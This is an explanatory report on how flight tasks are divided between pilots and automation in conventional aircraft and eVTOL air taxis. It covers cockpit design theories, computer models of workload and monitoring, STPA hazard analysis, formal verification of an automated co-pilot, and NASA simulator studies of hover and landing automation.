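Schutte and colleagues base their rule on why an aircraft needs a human at all. They argue that the pilot is there for emergencies and for situations too complex or unexpected for the automation. In this approach, which Schutte calls "complemation", the designer gives the pilot the tasks that help in that role, even some that a machine does better, and uses automation to make up for human weaknesses such as forgetfulness.

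SAFEdeck, their cockpit design, applies it to the level-off. The pilot enters 10,000 feet on a panel, which sets a target but does not make the aircraft level off there. As the aircraft approaches 10,000 feet, an alert reminds the pilot to level off. The pilot does so with the stick, and the automation makes the final small corrections. It can then hold the altitude until the next major change. The pilot stays aware of where the aircraft is and gets regular practice, while the automation keeps track of the target altitude, alerts the pilot, and handles the long stretches of routine flying.

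SAFEdeck also changes how automation hands over control. The automation stays connected until the pilot takes over, unless it has failed. If the pilot stops responding, the system alerts air traffic control and flies to a suitable airport for an emergency landing. The stick moves the same way whether the pilot or the automation is flying, so a pilot who takes over does not have to learn a new set of movements.

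The researchers compared a simplified SAFEdeck with manual flying and with conventional full automation. Twenty-four experienced pilots without instrument ratings each made four simulated flights of about an hour. With SAFEdeck they reported less mental demand and effort than in manual flying and noticed an automation failure sooner than with full automation, and they preferred it to both. Differences on the other measures favoured SAFEdeck but were not statistically significant. The earlier detection matches the theory's prediction, but the simulator had only moderate fidelity, and airline crews might respond differently. Under the theory, the reason for having a pilot is to handle unforeseen emergencies, and detecting a fault is only the first step in doing that.

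The approach has a price, because a person who levels off by hand will sometimes get it wrong. Let *a* be the extra risk of an accident per flight from such routine errors, after the automation has caught what it can. Let *u* be the chance per flight of an emergency that only a pilot could resolve, and *d* the amount by which staying involved raises the pilot's chance of resolving it. Involving the pilot makes flying safer if

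*u* × *d* > *a*.

If such an emergency occurred once in 100,000 flights and involvement raised the chance of success by ten percentage points, it would save one flight in a million. The routine errors would then have to cause fewer than one accident per million flights. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because the emergencies are so rare, but a designer who adopts Schutte's rule is assuming that involvement prevents more accidents than the routine errors cause.

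### Let the division change in flight

The division of work can change during a flight. A pilot may have time to fly by hand in cruise and need help during a diversion. Hancock distinguishes between dividing a task into parts, such as automatic control of height and manual control of direction, and alternating control of the whole task between pilot and automation. Alternation could preserve the pilot's skill, but at each handover, whoever takes over has to catch up with what the aircraft is doing.

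In adaptive automation, the system itself changes the division of work, for example when it detects that the pilot's workload is high. Dickerson and colleagues report that this could improve performance and situation awareness, but that the nuclear regulator's guidance does not adequately cover what should trigger a change or how operators' roles should shift. The same problem would arise in a cockpit. An autothrottle that engaged by itself during a busy descent would relieve the pilot of one task, but a pilot who missed the change might push the throttles and wonder why they moved back.

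The Playbook approach lets the pilot choose how to divide the work. Like a sports team, the pilot and the automation share a set of named plays, each of which covers several tasks. For example, a pilot with a sick passenger might call a "divert" play. The automation could compare nearby airports, check the fuel and prepare a route, while the pilot chose the airport and spoke to air traffic control. The pilot could also change the play, perhaps by ruling out an airport with a short runway. Calling a play takes less effort than delegating each task separately, and the pilot knows about the new division because the pilot ordered it.

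Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa built a Playbook interface for an aircraft with a single pilot and asked twenty pilots to evaluate it. The pilots preferred it for working with the automation, and interviews indicated that human-like communication would be critical for making decisions together. These findings are useful for understanding what pilots want, but they are weak evidence about safety because people can prefer an interface that does not improve their performance. The approach also depends on the pilot recognising the situation and having time to call a play, so it would suit a diversion with half an hour of fuel in reserve better than a blocked landing pad ten seconds away.

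### Responsibility without authority

Many of these allocations produce an authority–responsibility mismatch. If the autopilot fails to level off at 10,000 feet, the crew is responsible, so they have to check the altitude on the panel, the autopilot's mode and the level-off. Airline crews commonly call out when they have 1,000 feet to go, which in this descent gives them 40 seconds to catch an error.

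An allocation that lists only who flies the aircraft leaves out the work of monitoring the automation. Hancock cites earlier research showing that automating a task adds a monitoring task, and suggests that responsibility without control is itself stressful. The extra work can cancel out the benefit of automation. Bainbridge describes a study in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's.

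A designer can remove a mismatch by returning the task to the pilot, or by making the automation reliable enough that the pilot is no longer responsible for it. The second option requires someone else, such as the manufacturer or the airline, to accept responsibility. If the mismatch stays, the pilot needs enough information and time to monitor the automation, and a way to intervene. Neogi and colleagues argue that a safety analysis may not be able to assume the pilot will handle a failure if the pilot lacks the time, situation awareness or skill to respond. In that case, the pilot would still be blamed for an accident they could not prevent. Researchers can count such mismatches, and the monitoring they create, in computer models of an allocation.

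### Full autonomy or the best mix

A disagreement about the goal underlies these theories. Neogi and colleagues call it a fundamental open question whether aviation should look for the safest combination of people and machines or aim for full autonomy. If the goal is full autonomy, today's mixed cockpits are temporary, and redesigning them around the pilot's strengths makes little sense.

Advocates of full autonomy point out that investigators attribute most accidents to human error and that machines do not get tired or bored. They can also argue from Bainbridge's ironies. Boredom, lost skill and late takeovers are problems of systems that rely on a human backup, so a machine that never needs one would avoid them, although Bainbridge did not draw this conclusion. Some failures already leave the pilot with nothing useful to do. Dickerson and colleagues describe a comparable development in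 nuclear power, where physical effects such as natural circulation of the coolant may keep some new reactor designs safe without any human action.

Schutte and colleagues reply that aircraft are already highly automated and still have accidents that investigators blame on human error. This is only a limited reply, because human error can account for a large share of accidents even when there are far fewer of them. A better reply is that removing the pilot still leaves mistakes by designers, programmers and maintenance staff. Bainbridge warned that designers' errors could be a major source of operating problems. A faulty line of code can affect every aircraft that carries it, and removing the pilot leaves one fewer person to notice the problem.

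The main case for a mix of pilots and automation rests on events that nobody planned for. Neogi and colleagues argue that no design process will find every hazard, and that people are currently the main source of recovery from the ones it misses. They also admit that researchers know much less about how pilots succeed than about how they fail. The evidence on both sides is incomplete, because accident statistics leave out the flights that pilots saved, and lists of successful rescues do not show how often a well-designed machine would have done as well.

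The answer may differ from one function to another. Full autonomy is already the practical choice for stabilising an eVTOL aircraft. The case for keeping a person is stronger for decisions such as where to land after several things have gone wrong, when there may be minutes to think and no procedure to follow. But a pilot kept for those decisions must stay able to make them, which depends on what the pilot does during the rest of the flight.

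## Computer models and hazard analysis of an allocation

Designers can estimate what a pilot will be doing throughout a flight before anyone builds the cockpit, and they can do some of this on paper. In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues consider aircraft with remote pilots and divide the function of keeping aircraft apart into four steps that closely match the stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model. If the radio link fails, the remote pilot cannot send commands, so the aircraft must be able to operate safely by itself.

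That is a firm requirement, and finding it required no simulation. But a list of functions does not show whether two tasks will be due at the same time, or whether the pilot will have time for both.

### Simulating the work

Researchers at Georgia Tech developed a method called Work Models that Compute to answer such questions. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's final report on a project that NASA funded from 2006 to 2010, describes the method.

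The modeller first lists the actions that the flight requires, such as controlling airspeed or extending the flaps. For each action, the modeller specifies what information it needs, what it changes, how long it takes and when it is next due. The due time can depend on the flight. For a pilot checking progress towards a waypoint, the model uses

time to next check = distance to waypoint ÷ maximum airspeed.

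When the aircraft is 10 nautical miles from the waypoint, with a maximum speed of 300 knots, the simulated pilot checks again in two minutes. If the aircraft is flying at 250 knots, it will then be 1.7 nautical miles from the waypoint, and the following check comes 20 seconds later. The simulated pilot therefore checks more often as the waypoint gets closer.

Next, the modeller assigns each action to a person or a machine. This assignment can create new actions. In one of Johnson's examples, a pilot controlling airspeed directly makes an adjustment every two seconds. If the autopilot takes over, it makes 50 adjustments a second, but the pilot has to enter a target speed once a minute or after an instruction from air traffic control. Each entry takes two seconds.

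The modeller also records who is responsible for each outcome. When a different agent carries out the action (an authority–responsibility mismatch), the modeller adds a monitoring action for the responsible agent. For example, if the flight computer moves on to the next waypoint by itself, the pilot has to confirm that the computer chose the right one.

The software then simulates the flight. It puts all the actions in a queue by due time, gives the first one to its agent, works out when that action is next due and returns it to the queue. The simulated pilot can do only a limited number of actions at once. When a new action exceeds the limit, the pilot delays or interrupts a less important one and comes back to it later. The simulation produces a record of what the pilot was doing at each moment and which actions had to wait.

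### Eight metrics

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), by Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh, who worked on the project, presents eight metrics for comparing allocations.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Workload | How many actions the pilot has to do, how long they take and when they exceed the pilot's limit |
| Coherency | Whether each agent has whole functions or scattered pieces of them |
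| Responsibility and authority | How many functions the machine carries out while the pilot is responsible, and how much monitoring this adds |
| Interruption | How often the automation interrupts the pilot, for example during a checklist |
| Boundary conditions | How long the automation spends in conditions where it cannot meet its targets |
| Stability of the work | What share of the pilot's actions the pilot could not predict, or could not predict the timing of |
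| Adaptation | Whether the pilot can change their way of working to suit the situation |
| Mission performance | How well the flight meets its aims, such as saving fuel and obeying altitude limits |

An allocation can do well on one metric and badly on another, so the three researchers recommend considering the metrics together. The workload metric is also only a rough measure of workload. When modellers don't know how demanding each action is, they count every action as one unit, so pressing a switch counts as much as working out a new descent.

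### Four ways to fly an arrival

Johnson's case study applies the metrics to a simulated Boeing 747 descending from 31,000 feet to a runway in Los Angeles. It compares four allocations:

- **Highly automated:** controllers send instructions by data link straight to the flight management system, which manages the route and the descent.
- **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and programs them into the same system.
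- **Mixed:** the system manages the route over the ground, and the pilot sets altitude and speed targets on the autopilot panel.
- **Mostly manual:** the pilot sets the heading too.

The autopilot and autothrottle control the aircraft in all four, so even the "mostly manual" pilot is setting targets, which is level 2 on NASA's scale.

The researchers simulated a normal arrival, a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind of up to 80 knots. They also varied how the pilot worked. An opportunistic pilot reacts to immediate needs, a tactical pilot makes routine checks and a strategic pilot looks ahead. The limit on simultaneous actions was 3, 7 or 50, and 50 is in effect no limit. This gave 90 simulated flights for each allocation.

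| Average result | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight, with no effective limit | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions that belong wholly to one agent | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions with a mismatch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interrupted procedures per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds more than 400 feet off the planned descent after a late clearance | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

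The mixed allocation required the most actions because the pilot had to set targets for the descent and also monitor how the computer handled the route. Automating only the route in the mostly manual cockpit may therefore give the pilot more to do.

Full automation saved less work than one would expect from the number of actions. In a simulated flight that normally lasts 28 minutes, including about five minutes of cruise before the descent, the pilot using high automation had about 27 minutes of work. This was not significantly different from the total for the pilot flying mostly manually. Much of the work was monitoring. When the researchers limited the pilot to three simultaneous actions, the pilot dropped monitoring first. This result follows from the researchers' own assumption, because they had mostly given monitoring a lower priority than other work. The assumption is reasonable, since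 a skipped check usually has no immediate consequences, but the simulation does not test it.

No allocation was best for every disturbance. After a late clearance, the aircraft had to descend steeply, and it broke fewer altitude limits under the two less automated allocations because the pilot could directly command a faster descent. The two more automated allocations did better with the unexpected tailwind because the computer corrected the descent continuously, whereas a tactical pilot corrected it only once a minute.

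The late-clearance result also depends on the modellers' assumption that the pilot wouldn't notice the flight management system's preset limit on its rate of descent. A pilot could raise this limit. The simulation shows how much missing the limit would worsen the outcome, but not how often real pilots would miss it.

In the tailwind scenario, the strategic pilot in the mostly manual cockpit broke more altitude limits than less careful pilots did, but this looks like a product of the model. Johnson suggests that the tailwind brought the aircraft to its cleared altitude early, where it levelled off until the simulated controller issued the next clearance at a fixed time. By then it was too close to the next waypoint to descend in time. A real controller would probably have noticed and cleared it to descend sooner.

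The mismatch counts depend on a legal judgement. Johnson assumes the autopilot is certified to hold heading, speed and vertical speed, and so treats it as responsible for those tasks. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), Pritchett told a conference that a pilot can delegate authority to automation but never responsibility for a safe outcome. On that view, each allocation has three more mismatches, for counts of 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order stays the same, but the mostly manual cockpit goes from no mismatches to three.

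### One failing battery

Pritchett's group at Penn State later used the method to study monitoring in a drone delivery service, as Neogi and colleagues describe. The group simulated a day on which five electric vehicles flew 30 missions, 60 flights in total, with the work divided among several people and machines. One vehicle had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

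In this version, the software added monitoring actions during the run wherever authority and responsibility differed. The researchers compared basic, full and extended monitoring. None of the three caught the degraded battery without error. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked. All three also gave the team more tasks and more information to exchange.

When the team got busier, they delayed monitoring, sometimes until it was too late to help. A late delivery has immediate consequences, but a missed battery check goes unnoticed as long as the battery is good. Airlines protect against this by making monitoring an explicit crew duty, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need something similar.

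Accuracy also depended on what counted as a correct warning. Suppose a battery has lost a little capacity but can still power the next flight. A monitor that compares it with an ideal battery will raise an alarm. That alarm is correct if warnings are meant to report any loss of capacity, but false if they are meant to report that the vehicle can't complete its flight.

Neogi and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how serious the errors were. Even a low false-alarm rate can matter when faults are rare. As an invented example, suppose one departure in 60 has too little energy, and a check catches 90 per cent of these cases but also gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. It would produce about three false alarms for every correct one, and staff might start to ignore it. A designer therefore needs both rates. The study is good evidence that adding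 a monitor does not guarantee detection, but it does not show which form of monitoring to choose.

### Searching for unsafe combinations

The Penn State researchers knew about the bad battery because they had put it there, whereas hazard analysis is a search for dangers that a designer has not yet thought of. In conventional aircraft hazard analysis, analysts consider what would happen if each function failed and describe how the crew would respond. But accidents can also happen when nothing has failed. At Strasbourg in 1992, the autopilot did what its mode required, which was not what the crew had intended.

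System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed, covers both kinds of accident by treating safety as a problem of control. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, including the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to

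- leave it out;
- give it at all;
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why a person or machine might do these things. For example, a pilot might command a descent too late because the display was slow to update. They turn each reason into a design requirement, such as a maximum delay for the display.

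Two commands that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so an MIT team extended STPA to teams of controllers. Analysts using STPA-Teaming look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, and then for their causes.

Suppose an air taxi is moving slowly towards its landing pad when a drone appears straight ahead. The pilot and an automatic avoidance system can both move the aircraft sideways, and the flight computer adds their commands.

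| | Avoidance system does nothing | Avoidance system moves right |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot does nothing** | Unsafe: the aircraft continues towards the drone | Safe: it passes on the right |
| **Pilot moves left** | Safe: it passes on the left | Unsafe: the commands cancel and it continues towards the drone |

The top-left cell is a gap in authority. The pilot may be waiting for the system to act, while the system has not detected the drone. The bottom-right cell is an overlap, in which the pilot's response and the system's are both sensible. If the pilot cannot see that the system is already moving right, the cause is a missing display.

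A designer might fix the overlap by having the avoidance system switch off whenever the pilot moves the stick. But then a pilot who brushed the stick by accident would cancel the avoidance manoeuvre, perhaps without knowing it. A fix can create a new hazard, so the analysts have to repeat the exercise after each change.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of commands. Ten commands that each either happen or don't have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. The MIT team's algorithm keeps the work manageable by grouping commands into broader types and examining the details only where a combination of types looks hazardous.

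Such combinations may become more common. The team studied 101 interactions between components of aerospace systems and looked for nine patterns of joint control, including shared authority and transfers of authority. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these patterns. The team found most of its examples while reading research on teaming, so the examples may not represent the industry as a whole.

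STPA can show that a dangerous combination is possible but not how likely it is, so it cannot show whether a design meets a regulator's failure-probability target. The analysis also depends on the analysts' skill. Neogi and colleagues report that finding the causes of an unsafe combination still relies partly on rules of thumb.

### Proving that a team meets its requirements

Once designers have a list of requirements, they can use formal verification to try to prove mathematically that a design satisfies them. Unlike a simulation, which follows one flight at a time, a proof covers every situation that the model allows.

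Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies applied this approach to a pilot working with an autonomous co-pilot, in a NASA-funded project from 2021 to 2023. The setting was a large tilt-rotor carrying passengers between rural areas and a city centre. In one example, the co-pilot compared position readings from GPS, a laser sensor and motion sensors during landing. It warned the pilot when the readings differed and helped decide when to switch off a sensor that seemed faulty.

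The researchers' model included the pilot. They wrote a contract for each part of the system, stating what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. The AGREE software then checks whether the parts' guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole system.

Suppose the aircraft must stop using a faulty position sensor within ten seconds, and that the contracts guarantee a warning from the co-pilot within two seconds, a response from the pilot within five, and disconnection of the sensor by the flight computer within one. The design passes because the total is at most eight seconds. The proof is weakest at the pilot's five seconds, which is a prediction about a person. Engineers can test the co-pilot and the flight computer against their contracts, and redesign them if necessary. If a busy pilot takes nine seconds, the aircraft misses its requirement even though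 the logic of the proof is correct.

A contract describes what a part should do, but the part's program may do something else. The co-pilot ran on Soar, a system for building software that makes decisions by applying rules. The researchers translated its program into a form that the tool nuXmv could check against selected safety properties. They also added faults to the model to see how these would affect the work of the pilot and co-pilot. Keeping all the assumptions in one place helped them catch conflicts when they reassigned tasks.

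In one version, the co-pilot learned how large an error had to be before the pilot wanted to hear about it, and the researchers proved that this version also met each requirement. The co-pilot trained on scripted responses, which may be more consistent than a real pilot's, and its preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials. It raised fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and different phases of flight. But the result depended on the starting values, and the researchers had no firm rule for when to stop training.

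A proof also can't protect against a dangerous situation that the model omits. A group at Iowa State University developed STPA+ to address this. Before starting the proof, analysts look for wrongly defined safety rules, badly designed controllers, and controllers whose internal model of the system they control is wrong. In the air taxi and drone example, a proof that each controller always steers away from obstacles would miss the collision unless the analysts first added a rule that the two commands must not cancel each other out. STPA+ makes omissions less likely, but analysts can only add the dangers they think of.

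### Surprise

The simulated pilots in these models may be late, or drop a task when they are busy, but when they act, they carry out the action the modeller specified. A real pilot who is surprised might misread the situation, fix on the wrong instrument, or do nothing for several seconds. To include such behaviour, a modeller would have to know in advance how often it happens and what form it takes, which is what the designer is trying to find out.

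Johnson's results show the effect of this gap. The late clearance, the change of route and the tailwind did not raise the simulated pilot's workload, although they would be expected to keep a real crew busy. Johnson notes that the model did not describe every possible response to these events. The count includes a pilot's work to understand the problem or discuss it with a colleague only if the modeller listed it.

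Pilots also improvise more on routine flights than written procedures suggest. Pritchett told the 2026 conference that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. A model built from published procedures may omit much of this work, and would then underestimate both the pilot's workload and what would be lost by removing the pilot.

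Evidence that the metrics work is limited. Johnson counts them as valid if they detect problems that earlier research had linked to automation, such as extra monitoring, and they did detect several. But the modellers knew that research when they built the model, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about real pilots would be.

These models provide stronger evidence against an allocation than for it. If a simulated pilot who never hesitates or makes a mistake cannot finish a task in time, a real pilot is unlikely to manage it, and the designer can reject the allocation without building anything. But if the simulated pilot finishes with three seconds to spare, a real pilot who takes four seconds to understand an unexpected alarm would still fail. Researchers can measure that delay by putting pilots in a simulator without telling them what will go wrong. They can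 also apply most of the eight metrics in the simulator, so they can compare the checks that real pilots skip with those the model predicted they would skip.

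## Simulator experiments on flight control and landing

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, people operate a simulated aircraft. NASA has used this method for eVTOL aircraft in its Automation Enabled Pilot studies. Pilots fly NASA's lift-plus-cruise concept while researchers vary how much the computer helps with slowing down, hovering and landing. The first study took place in February 2022 and the second in May and June 2024, and NASA scheduled a third for July 2025.

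### Fixed tasks, fixed limits

Regulators have approved aircraft with indirect flight control under "special conditions", which they write for one novel feature of one design. Reporting the first study, Feary and colleagues doubted that regulators could write these conditions fast enough for the number of eVTOL designs, and they looked for a test that would work for all of them. They adapted ADS-33, a US Army standard for how helicopters handle. The standard did not depend on a conventional cockpit, because the Army developed it for a programme that included a fly-by-wire helicopter with unusual controls.

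The standard breaks a mission into short tasks, such as stopping over a marked point. Each task has two sets of limits. A pilot who stays within the tighter set achieves "desired" performance, and one who stays within only the looser set achieves "adequate" performance. The limits come from the job, such as the size of a landing pad, so they are the same for every aircraft and every level of automation.

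Military helicopters have defined missions, such as scouting or carrying cargo, but civil rules do not require a manufacturer to specify one, so NASA had to assume how air taxis would operate. For example, it assumed that they would fly fast for as long as possible, to save energy and reduce noise, and then slow by 2.5 knots per second. Feary and colleagues call this rate aggressive by the standards of current vertical-landing aircraft. If operators choose a gentler approach, some of the difficulties pilots had in the simulator may disappear.

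Starting from the mission can also expose dangers that arise without any component failing, provided that the testers include the situation that causes them.

### Rating the aircraft and the effort

Two pilots can land equally precisely even when one finds it easy and the other has no spare capacity. To detect this difference, NASA asked pilots to rate each run on two scales.

The Cooper-Harper scale (1969) rates an aircraft's handling by how well the pilot can perform the task and how much "compensation" this takes, meaning extra effort to make up for the aircraft's faults. The Bedford scale (1984) rates workload by how much mental capacity the pilot has left for other tasks. On both scales, the pilot answers a series of questions to reach a rating from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

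| Rating | Cooper-Harper: handling | Bedford: workload |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (Level 1) | Satisfactory without improvement | Low, with capacity for other tasks |
| 4–6 (Level 2) | Good enough to do the task, but needs improvement | Tolerable, with less capacity to spare |
| 7–9 (Level 3) | Major deficiencies | Too high to tolerate |
| 10 | Uncontrollable | Task impossible |

The Cooper-Harper rating depends partly on the performance limits set for the task. Suppose the desired limit for a landing is five feet from the target and the adequate limit is ten. A pilot who lands eight feet away has achieved only adequate performance, so the rating can be no better than 5, even if the landing felt easy.

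Averages of these ratings need care because they treat every step as equal. The step from 3 to 4 takes an aircraft from satisfactory to needing improvement, while the step from 4 to 5 leaves it in the same group.

### The first study: three ways to command the aircraft

In the first study, six test pilots flew three tasks, each in calm air and in a 17-knot wind from the most difficult direction. The table gives some of the limits.

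| Task | What the pilot had to do | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision hover | Move diagonally to a marked point, stop and hold position | Steady within 8 seconds; position within 3 feet | 12 seconds; 6 feet |
| Heliport approach | Descend at 70 knots, start slowing at about 200 feet and cross the edge of the landing area at 5 knots | Speed within 2 knots; within 5 feet of the centre line | 5 knots; 10 feet |
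| Rejected take-off | Accelerate from a hover to 80 knots, then stop as fast as possible | Within 20 feet of the line; stopped within 25 seconds | 50 feet; 35 seconds |

The pilots used three command schemes. In the first, they commanded speeds and directions with both hands. The second combined some of these commands so a pilot could control position in the hover with one hand. In the third, the pilot moved a target point on a map and the computer flew the aircraft to it. Five pilots flew three tasks in two winds with all three schemes, and a sixth did the same with only two of the schemes, for a total of 102 runs.

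In the precision hover, the most automated scheme's extra layer of control slowed the aircraft's response, so pilots tended to overshoot the target. Some also fell into pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot sees no immediate response to a correction, corrects again, and then has to reverse the excess. A map display that predicted where the aircraft would stop made the task manageable. Without it, the overall ratings fell into Level 3, and some pilots said they could not meet the limits.

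On the heliport approach, nearly all the pilots met the desired limits until they began to slow down. The final part was harder, especially in wind. An aircraft flying in a crosswind points its nose partly into the wind to stay on track, and has to straighten before it lands. The rudder weakened as the aircraft slowed, and the lifting rotors were slow to respond. Some pilots lost control of the direction of the nose, and others kept control by flying too fast. One pilot's run was a success judged by position data alone, but he said he was not sure how he had met the desired limits and did not think he could do it again.

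During the rejected take-off, the effect of a yaw command changed with speed. Above a certain speed, a steady command held the nose at an angle to the airflow. As the aircraft slowed below that speed, the same command turned the nose continuously, which helped to push the aircraft off the centre line. In wind, more automation could not make up for the aircraft's lack of control power.

This study is better evidence about the test method than about automation. The tasks exposed handling faults, as intended, but many of those faults came from the slow rotors of one simulated aircraft. If pilots using the third scheme need a map to hover accurately, they have to divide their attention between the map and the view outside, an issue the researchers left for later.

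### The second study: three levels of help

In the second study, NASA kept the basic controls the same and varied how much the automation helped the pilot slow to a hover. NASA calls these levels of help AHA-0, AHA-1 and AHA-2, for "assistive hover automation". The table gives them descriptive names because they are separate from the eight levels of NASA's Pilot-Automation Interaction framework.

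| Level of help | How the aircraft slows | What the map shows | What the pilot still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual slowing (AHA-0) | The pilot slows to 10 knots by hand, and the automation then brings the aircraft to a stop | A line along the predicted track | Controls speed, direction and height, and corrects for drift |
| Automatic slowing (AHA-1) | The automation slows the aircraft by 2.5 knots a second and straightens the nose | A circle at the predicted stopping point, which moves with the wind | Controls height and corrects for drift |
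| Fixed-point slowing (AHA-2) | The automation adjusts the slowing to reach a chosen point | A circle fixed to the ground | Mainly controls height |

The pilots trained for a day in a fixed simulator and then flew about 45 approaches in NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator. Its cab travels inside a 120-foot (37-metre) tower, so the pilot feels much of the acceleration. *Effects of Motion Fidelity on Pilot Performance Using Mixed-Reality Visuals* describes a separate experiment in the same facility, in which eleven pilots landed a lift-plus-cruise aircraft under four conditions, from no motion to full motion. The condition affected how they flew the final approach and touched down, so landing results from a fixed simulator may not carry over to a real aircraft.

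Pilots flew down either a 6-degree path at 70 knots or a 12-degree path at 45 knots. The lower speed kept the steep descent below 1,000 feet a minute. The weather was calm or included a headwind, crosswind or tailwind with gusts. On some runs, the aircraft came out of cloud 250 feet above the ground.

The touchdown limits drew on the military standard and on the FAA's tests for pilots. "Adequate" roughly matches the standard for a commercial pilot, and "desired" the higher standard for an airline pilot. Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues (2025), in *Simulator Evaluations of Assistive Hover Automation Concepts*, list them:

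| Measure | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 5 feet | 10 feet |
| Overshoot beyond the landing zone | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| Descent rate | 240 feet a minute | 360 feet a minute |
| Forward speed | 2 knots | 4 knots |
| Sideways speed | 1 knot | 2 knots |
| Time in the hover | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Heading error | 5 degrees | 10 degrees |

The hover limit exists because the batteries drain and heat up quickly when the rotors carry all the weight. NASA also set the time limits tighter than it expected normal operations to require, to make differences between the levels easier to detect.

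The published accounts give different numbers of pilots and test pilots. Lombaerts and colleagues analyse data from 11 pilots, six of them test pilots. Monk, Feary and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Pilot Experience during Motion-Simulated eVTOL Approaches*, analyse data from ten, five of them test pilots. Their paper relies on eye tracking, and one pilot took off the tracking glasses because they were tiring, which probably explains the difference.

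The tailwind figures are harder to reconcile. Lombaerts and colleagues give 17 knots, while Monk and colleagues and Feary and colleagues give 10. The difference matters because a tailwind adds to speed over the ground. An aircraft that needs 500 metres to stop from 70 knots in still air needs about 610 metres with a 10-knot wind from 45 degrees behind, and about 690 metres with a 17-knot one. The results show that such winds make landing harder, but they cannot be used to set a safe limit until NASA resolves the discrepancy.

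### Better landings with more help

The ratings improved at each step. Handling and workload ratings were so similar, with 92 per cent of the pairs within one point of each other, that Monk and colleagues combined them. The landing measurements mostly agree with the pilots' opinions:

| Result | Manual slowing | Automatic slowing | Fixed-point slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating (lower is better) | 5.40 | 4.67 | 3.46 |
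| Median rating | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance from the target | Some very large misses in tailwinds | Some very large misses in tailwinds | Generally the smallest, in every wind |
| Overshoot | Beyond the adequate limit in some conditions, especially tailwinds | Generally adequate | Generally desired |
| Hover time from final approach | Over 30 seconds in a significant share of runs | 15 to 30 seconds in about half of runs | Within 30 seconds in all runs |

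Pilots who slowed the aircraft manually could avoid overshooting by slowing early, but they then took longer to land. In calm air on the 6-degree path, for example, two of nine pilots met the desired hover time, five met only the adequate limit and two missed both. Fixed-point slowing largely removed this trade-off, because the computer could calculate when to slow down.

The improvement was limited to what the computer controlled. None of the three levels of automation helped with height, and pilots followed the descent path about equally well at each level. The aircraft stayed closer to the centre line on final approach when pilots had more help, but the advantage shrank when Lombaerts and colleagues included the turn before final approach. Heading at touchdown showed no clear pattern, and pilots said they ignored it when they were busy.

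More help also made the ratings less sensitive to wind. Half the tailwind runs with manual slowing received a rating of 7 or worse. Only three runs with fixed-point slowing did, all in a tailwind. Across all levels of help, the mean rating was 3.86 in calm air, 4.43 in a headwind, 4.80 in a crosswind and 4.91 in a tailwind.

Steep approaches remained uncomfortable. Slowing by 2.5 knots a second exerts a force of about 0.13 g, which is within the comfort limit of 0.2 g that NASA set for passengers. But on steep approaches with a tailwind and low cloud, at least half the pilots exceeded even the adequate limit of 0.3 g, whatever the level of automation, because they came out of the cloud with too little time left to slow gently. Some also disliked the nose-down view, which one described as "a face full of dirt". A procedure that allowed more time would probably improve passenger comfort more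 than a higher level of automation would.

Practice might explain part of the difference in ratings between the levels, but probably not all of it. Each pilot began the day with six longer approaches, all with manual slowing, so manual slowing had more runs from before the pilots had settled in. But those runs had only calm air or a headwind, which should have made them easier. When Lombaerts and colleagues left out the longer approaches and compared the levels across runs in random order, fixed-point slowing still came out best.

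The small number of pilots is a more serious weakness. Monk and colleagues report a statistically significant link between help and ratings, but their 311 uninterrupted landings came from only ten people, and ratings from the same person tend to be alike. Lombaerts and colleagues say that their group is too small for a full statistical analysis. The direction of the effect is still convincing, since the ratings and most of the landing measures agree and all but one of the 11 pilots preferred fixed-point slowing, but its size for pilots in general is much less certain.

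### Less time looking outside

The eye-tracking glasses showed that, with the two automatic levels, the share of time pilots spent looking at flight displays inside the cockpit rose by 9 to 14 percentage points on final approach. During a 28-second deceleration, pilots would therefore have two and a half to four seconds less to look outside.

The circle on the map was probably a major reason pilots looked down. They checked where the aircraft would stop, and they checked slightly more often with automatic slowing, where the circle moved with the wind. But only the two automatic levels had a circle, so NASA changed the automation and the display together. The experiment cannot show whether pilots looked down because the computer was slowing the aircraft or because there was something new to look at. If the display was the reason, a designer might recover some of the lost time by projecting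 the circle onto the windscreen.

The figures may also overstate how much pilots looked for traffic, because Monk and colleagues count the belly camera as an outside view. The camera shows the ground directly beneath the aircraft on a cockpit screen, in place of the map, so it cannot show an aircraft approaching from ahead. Pilots switched it on in 86 per cent of uninterrupted landings and found it useful for positioning.

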